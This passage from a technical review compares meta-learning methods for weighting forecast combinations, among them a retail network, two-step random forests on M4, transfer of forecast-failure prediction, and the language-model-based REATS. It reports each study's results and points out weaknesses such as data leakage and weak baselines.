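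The network with hand-picked features and FFORMA with the same features differ by 0.4%. This is the study's closest measure of the value of training on the combined forecast's error, but the two methods also use different learners.

The network that selected a single model did worst. It was trained on which model had won on each series, and exponential smoothing won most often, even though its average error was about 18% higher than that of boosted trees. The classifier in the example of four growing products failed for the same reason.

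Promotions have almost no effect on the weights, although they affect sales considerably. Most of the candidate models already use promotion data, and Ma and Fildes suggest that the sales history reflects much of the effect of promotions. However, the network's advantage over equal weights was 2.5% in weeks with a promotion and 1.7% in other weeks.

Ma and Fildes's main practical advice is to build a pool that mixes models fitted to each series with models trained on many series. The four best models in training were all trained on many series, and their average was hardly better than boosted trees alone. The network scored 0.995 with only models trained on many series in the pool and 0.982 with only individually fitted models. It did best with both, at 0.968. The published table swaps the labels of the first two results, but the text and the direction of the forecasts' bias support this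 reading. Ma and Fildes advise keeping the individually fitted models simple, with few past weeks as inputs, and letting the others be more complex. They also advise training the meta-learner to find the best combination instead of the best model.

The test rows include products with no training rows from the same store. On these new products, the network's error was 0.975 times that of boosted trees, compared with 0.966 times on familiar products. The network's gain over equal weights was 1.7% on new products and 1.8% on familiar ones, and its gain over weights based on past accuracy was 1.1% and 1.0%, respectively. The learned weights therefore worked about as well on series the meta-learner had not trained on as on those it had.

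However, each of these products already had 48 weeks of sales, and many may have been in the training data through other stores, so the result is little evidence of performance on newly launched products. It is also little evidence of performance on products with interrupted sales, which Ma and Fildes left out. The test covers only five forecast periods, so rank tests over thousands of rows make differences of 1% look more certain than they are.

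### New series from the same collection

The retail test mixes new series with later periods, whereas *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* tests only on new series. It trains on one half of its microeconomic M4 series and forecasts the other, then swaps the halves. It computes 130 features each from the series, its changes and its logarithms, and gives all 390 to two random forests.

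1. The first forest predicts the rank of each of 22 forecasting methods for the series. The ranks in its training data are averages over six error measures.
2. The second forest predicts how many of the top-ranked methods to combine.
3. The chosen methods get weights proportional to 1 ÷ rank. With three methods, the weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

The combined forecasts had an sMAPE of 9.21%, compared with 11.05% for Theta and 11.41% for M4's benchmark. Their MASE was 1.153, compared with 1.332 for Theta. Their sMAPE was 17% lower than Theta's on monthly series and 12% lower on daily and weekly ones. Weighting the top-ranked methods equally gave an sMAPE of 9.25%, so weighting them by rank helped very little.

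The size of the gain from meta-learning is unclear, because Theta and the M4 benchmark are the only baselines. Averaging all 22 methods equally, or weighting them by inverse error, might have achieved much of the same improvement.

The test may also have been easy. The outcomes in both halves come from the ends of their series, so the forests may have benefited from shocks shared by the two halves and from near-copies split between them. The gain over the M4 benchmark was 19%, about twice the 9.4% that Smyl's winning entry achieved in the competition, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the series and horizons differ.

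### New collections

Meta-learning is harder when the test series come from a different collection than the training series. FFORMS only matched common automatic methods between M1 and M3, and FFORMPP was less accurate than repeating the last value on M4's daily series. Talagala and colleagues say it covers only series with features like those of the M competitions. But *Two-Step Meta-Learning* cites 2018 work by Ali, Gabrys and Budka that found meta-learning effective even when the training and test series came from different domains.

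Inácio and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, predicting when a forecast will fail. They trained boosted trees on the rows they had built from M3 and M1, using features of the recent past as inputs. The target is roughly the share of a series' other forecasts that had smaller errors. If a series has 19 forecasts and 15 of the other 18 had smaller errors, the target is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. This puts all series on the same scale, which should help the trees work on other collections. The forecaster then withholds the forecasts with the highest predicted values.

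For later periods of the series used in training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was between 0.71 and 0.90. These figures may be too high. The number of rows implies that forecast origins in the monthly data are about three months apart, while each forecast covers six months, so neighbouring rows share outcomes. If the last training row overlapped the test period, the trees were trained on some of the outcomes used to test them.

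The trees trained on M3's monthly series and applied unchanged to M1's had correlations with forecast error of 0.63 and 0.57 for two neural forecasters. A simple rule that flags a series when its recent errors have varied a lot had a correlation of 0.54 for both. On monthly tourism series, the simple rule did better than the unadapted trees for one of the two forecasters. The width of the prediction interval, another common warning sign, had correlations of about −0.27 and −0.25 on the tourism series, so wider intervals went with smaller errors.

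The third test adapted the trees using about 30% of the forecast origins in the new collection, all from before the test period. The table shows the average sMAPE, as a fraction, of the forecasts that remain from one of the two networks after about 40% are withheld. The oracle withholds the forecasts that turned out worst.

| Training collection → test collection | All forecasts | Adapted trees | Recent-error rule | Oracle |
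|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 → monthly tourism | 0.288 | **0.215** | 0.228 | 0.172 |
| M1 → quarterly tourism | 0.272 | **0.180** | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| M3 → quarterly M1 | 0.143 | **0.042** | 0.084 | 0.033 |

The adapted trees beat the simple rule in all three cases, though only by 6% on monthly tourism data. With the other network, on quarterly M1 data, the simple rule was better when the forecaster withheld only 5% or 10%. Adaptation also makes the task easier, because the trees then forecast later periods of series they have trained on. A retailer that buys a foreign chain could adapt its trees in the same way if it gets the chain's sales history.

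This kind of transfer does not show that a choice of model would also transfer. Knowing that December is hard to forecast does not tell us whether ARIMA or Theta will do better in December. A retailer also cannot withhold 40% of its forecasts, because it still has to order stock. It could use the predictions to send difficult cases to an analyst, but it would need to account for the size of the errors, since a bad forecast for milk may still be better than a typical one for model aeroplanes.

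### New candidate models

*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to set the weights for each series, so a forecaster can change the pool by changing the text given to the language model.

1. Software computes features such as trend, noise and seasonality, and writes them out as text with labels like "strong".
2. It finds the three most similar series in the training data and looks up the weights that would have been best for them in hindsight.
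3. The language model, a small one with 1.7 billion parameters, receives all this with a description of each candidate. It writes an explanation and then the weights as whole percentages.

Training has two stages. In the first, the language model learns to imitate explanations that fixed rules generate from the best weights. Because those rules start from the answer, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how the model arrived at its weights. In the second stage, the model writes several answers for each series and gets a reward for each:

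reward = 1 ÷ (1 + 20δ)

Here δ is the squared error of the combined forecast minus that of the best possible weights. The formula gives 0.83 when δ is 0.01, 0.33 when δ is 0.1 and 0.02 when δ is 2. It separates good answers from slightly better ones and keeps one very bad answer from hiding the differences between the rest.

Zhang and colleagues used eight public datasets on electricity, electrical transformers, weather, traffic and exchange rates, and forecast 96 steps ahead from 96 steps of history. They trained the language model on four small neural forecasters, then tested it on four pretrained forecasters it had not seen and on pools that mixed familiar and new forecasters. The test periods come after the training periods but are from the same datasets, so the study tests transfer to new forecasters but not to new datasets.

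Each cell of the table gives the mean squared error averaged over all eight datasets, followed by the average without Weather. The fixed weights, one set per dataset, are the ones that would have been best in the training period.

| Candidates in the test | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Best fixed weights | REATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.317 / 0.335 | 0.142 / 0.133 | 0.135 / 0.125 | **0.108 / 0.121** |
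| Four new pretrained models | 0.202 / 0.207 | 0.178 / 0.188 | 0.160 / 0.172 | **0.144 / 0.164** |
| Mix of familiar and new | 0.501 / 0.534 | 0.161 / 0.145 | 0.149 / **0.134** | **0.123** / 0.138 |

Across all eight datasets, REATS has errors 10% to 20% lower than the best fixed weights. Without the Weather dataset, its advantage shrinks to 3.5% on familiar candidates and 5% on new ones, and it does 3% worse on mixed pools. In the mixed pool on Weather, every candidate had an error of at least 0.437, while REATS had an error of 0.022. The gap probably comes from a few windows in which some candidates' forecasts are wildly wrong. Avoiding these forecasts is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well REATS sets weights on ordinary series.

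On Traffic with the four new pretrained models, REATS had an error of 0.141, compared with 0.091 for inverse-error weights and 0.083 for the best single model. One candidate had an error of 0.988, and REATS probably gave it too much weight. Inverse-error weights automatically reduce the influence of such a model.

On the Electricity dataset, which records the consumption of 321 clients, combining models gained little when one candidate was strong. With the familiar pool, REATS had an error of 0.1476, while the best single candidate had 0.1472. With the new pretrained models, REATS had an error of 0.361, compared with 0.374 for the best single model and 0.448 for inverse-error weights. Inverse-error weights are a weak baseline here, since the best single model's error was 17% lower.

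The system also has some prior information about the new candidates. Zhang and colleagues first run them on the training data to find the best weights for similar series, then give those weights to the language model, which amounts to a backtest. Without these retrieved examples, the error in one test on new candidates rose from 0.172 to 0.347. No baseline uses only the average of the retrieved weights, so it is unclear how much the language model adds.

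In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained REATS on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other seven. It generally had a lower average error than the baselines, which is some evidence that it transfers between collections. But one or two datasets can again dominate a plain average of squared errors.

REATS takes 1.1 seconds to set the weights for each series, so it would take about nine hours for Walmart's 30,490 product-store series, plus the time the candidate models take to forecast. Inverse-error weights also need a backtest, but calculating them afterwards takes almost no time.
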